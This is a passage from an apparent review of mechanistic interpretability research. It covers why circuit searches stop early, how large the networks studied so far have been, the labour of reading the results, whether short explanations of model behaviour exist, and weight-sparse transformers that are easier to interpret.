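More careful searches can also stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components whose values the network combines with exclusive or:

$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad 0$$

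The output is always $x_2$, so the first component alone would be enough. But a search that removes components one at a time would drop only the sixth, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. A search that also tried removing several at once could still end with the second and fourth, which together compute $x_2$ in two steps as $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, because neither works without the other.

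Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit matches the network, within a small tolerance, for every slight change to an input image. An ordinary search on four image tasks took less than a second per circuit, but its circuits passed this test only 10% to 47% of the time. Their method's circuits always passed and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find. The networks were small, and the software that produces such proofs cannot yet handle the largest models.

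DAS searches for subspaces instead of sets of neurons, so none of these circuit results directly applies to it. It uses gradient descent, which often finds a good subspace quickly but isn't guaranteed to find the best one, so a failed search is weak evidence against a hypothesis.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives conditions under which one can quickly find a low-level model that is similar to the original and that the high-level model abstracts exactly. One condition is that each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. Although this method counts as fast, it can still be too slow for large networks because its running time grows with the number of interventions multiplied by the number of inputs. That product is already 65 million for single swaps between two-digit sums.

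### How large the networks have been

Researchers have tested hypotheses on much larger networks than Alpaca. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and asked it what one of them believes a container holds. Interchange interventions supported a hypothesised algorithm in which the model stores pointers to earlier information and follows them when it answers.

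Circuit searches have also reached larger models. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues search for circuits by adjusting all the connections together with gradient descent. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, they found circuits that evaluate logical expressions using less than 0.04% of the model's connections. Someone would still have to explain what more than a thousand connections do.

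Researchers have applied each method below to networks at least as large as the one shown:

| Method | Network | Task | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Tracking beliefs in stories | The algorithm and the stories |
| DAS | Llama-3.1-8B | Adding months and numbers | Two competing algorithms |
| Boundless DAS | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Checking a price range | Four algorithms and seven layers |
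| HyperDAS | Llama3-8B | Recalling facts about cities and other entities | A description of the variable and the layer |
| PLOT | Gemma-2-2B | Multiple-choice questions | The algorithm |
| Bucketing | Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling a city's language | The task and a first hypothesis |
| Agents that explain circuits | Llama-3-8B | Adding three numbers | The circuit |
| Edge pruning | CodeLlama-13B | Evaluating logical expressions | The task and the interpretation |
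| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Varied prompts | Prompts, labels and groups |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | Gemma-2-2B | Choosing between a prompt and stored facts | Test prompts and interpretation |
| Splitting the weights | 67 million parameters | Ordinary text | Interpretation of the pieces |
| Translation into D-RASP | Small GPT-2-style transformers | Algorithms and formal languages | The task and a library of operations |
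| MIPS | Small recurrent networks | Simple algorithms | The task and the allowed symbols |
| UCAD | 96 hidden neurons | Divisibility by 6 | The number of factors and concepts to compare |

Methods that produce a whole high-level model without a hypothesis have been applied only to far smaller networks than the others in this table. Unsupervised methods can reach commercial models, as the work on Claude shows, but people then have to build the high-level model themselves, the step that UCAD and program extraction try to automate. Parameter counts are also a misleading measure of progress at the top of the table. The networks may have billions of parameters, but each high-level model describes one narrow task, usually with only a few variables.

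### The work of reading the results

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Labelling them all at one minute each would take one person about 250 working years. Researchers label only the features that appear in a graph, but that is slow too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours.

Language models can take over much of this work. They already label features, group them and write explanations of circuits, although agents still misread experiments and write tests that cover only part of the claim. Newer models are better than the ones used in most of these studies, so current error rates are probably lower than the published ones.

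Using agents to try more hypotheses also produces more false positives. If 1% of wrong hypotheses pass a test by accident, a researcher who tries four hypotheses will rarely be misled, but an agent that tries 1,000 wrong ones should expect about ten to pass. Agents that propose more explanations therefore need stricter tests, such as whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs or whether an absurd variable fits equally well.

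### Whether a short explanation exists

A search for a high-level causal model can succeed only if a short one exists, and there probably isn't one for a language model as a whole. A high-level model that could answer questions about every city would have to contain the facts about every city, just as the model for RAVEL contains a table of countries, languages and continents. The table would make the model long, even if the rule for using it is short.

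Even narrow behaviour can be complicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed three mechanisms to explain how models find one item in a list, and the importance of each mechanism changes with the item's position. Marks and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement lost most of the model's performance once it was small enough for people to label.

There is also evidence that mechanisms can be general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different versions of a task, scoring a circuit 1 if it does as well as the full model. Circuits found on any one of three wordings of the task scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on all three wordings.

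Results were less consistent when the versions differed in complexity. A circuit found on the simplest of seven versions scored at most 0.06 on any of them, including its own. One found on the middle version scored between 0.91 and 1.09 on all seven. Since the second circuit also worked on the simplest version, the first search had probably failed, and the model may well use the same components for all seven. But we can't tell from these scores whether the shared components follow a short algorithm, and different versions of one task cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

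### Faster searches and more readable networks

On an optimistic view, researchers could explain the behaviour that matters most one piece at a time, without needing one short explanation of the entire model. Each piece is also taking less work. Boundless DAS removed the search over subspace sizes, and Chang and colleagues greatly reduced the search over layers. Once someone has a good hypothesis and a likely site, a swap takes little more computation than running the network, so testing a 70-billion-parameter model mainly requires enough computing power.

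Researchers could also train networks that are easier to understand. Interchange intervention training builds a chosen algorithm into a network, and the Discrete Transformer restricts each part to operations that are easy to extract. Both limit what the network can learn, so they are hard to use for a general language model.

A less restrictive approach is to limit the number of connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by training small language models with most weights fixed at zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

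One of these circuits determines whether a Python string should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. This circuit is already close to a high-level model because each part has a clear role and few connections to anything else.

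The sparse models were easier to read, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations, so that changing a readable feature in the sparse model would change the ordinary model's behaviour. The results were preliminary, but they suggest how researchers might use a sparse model to form hypotheses about an ordinary one.
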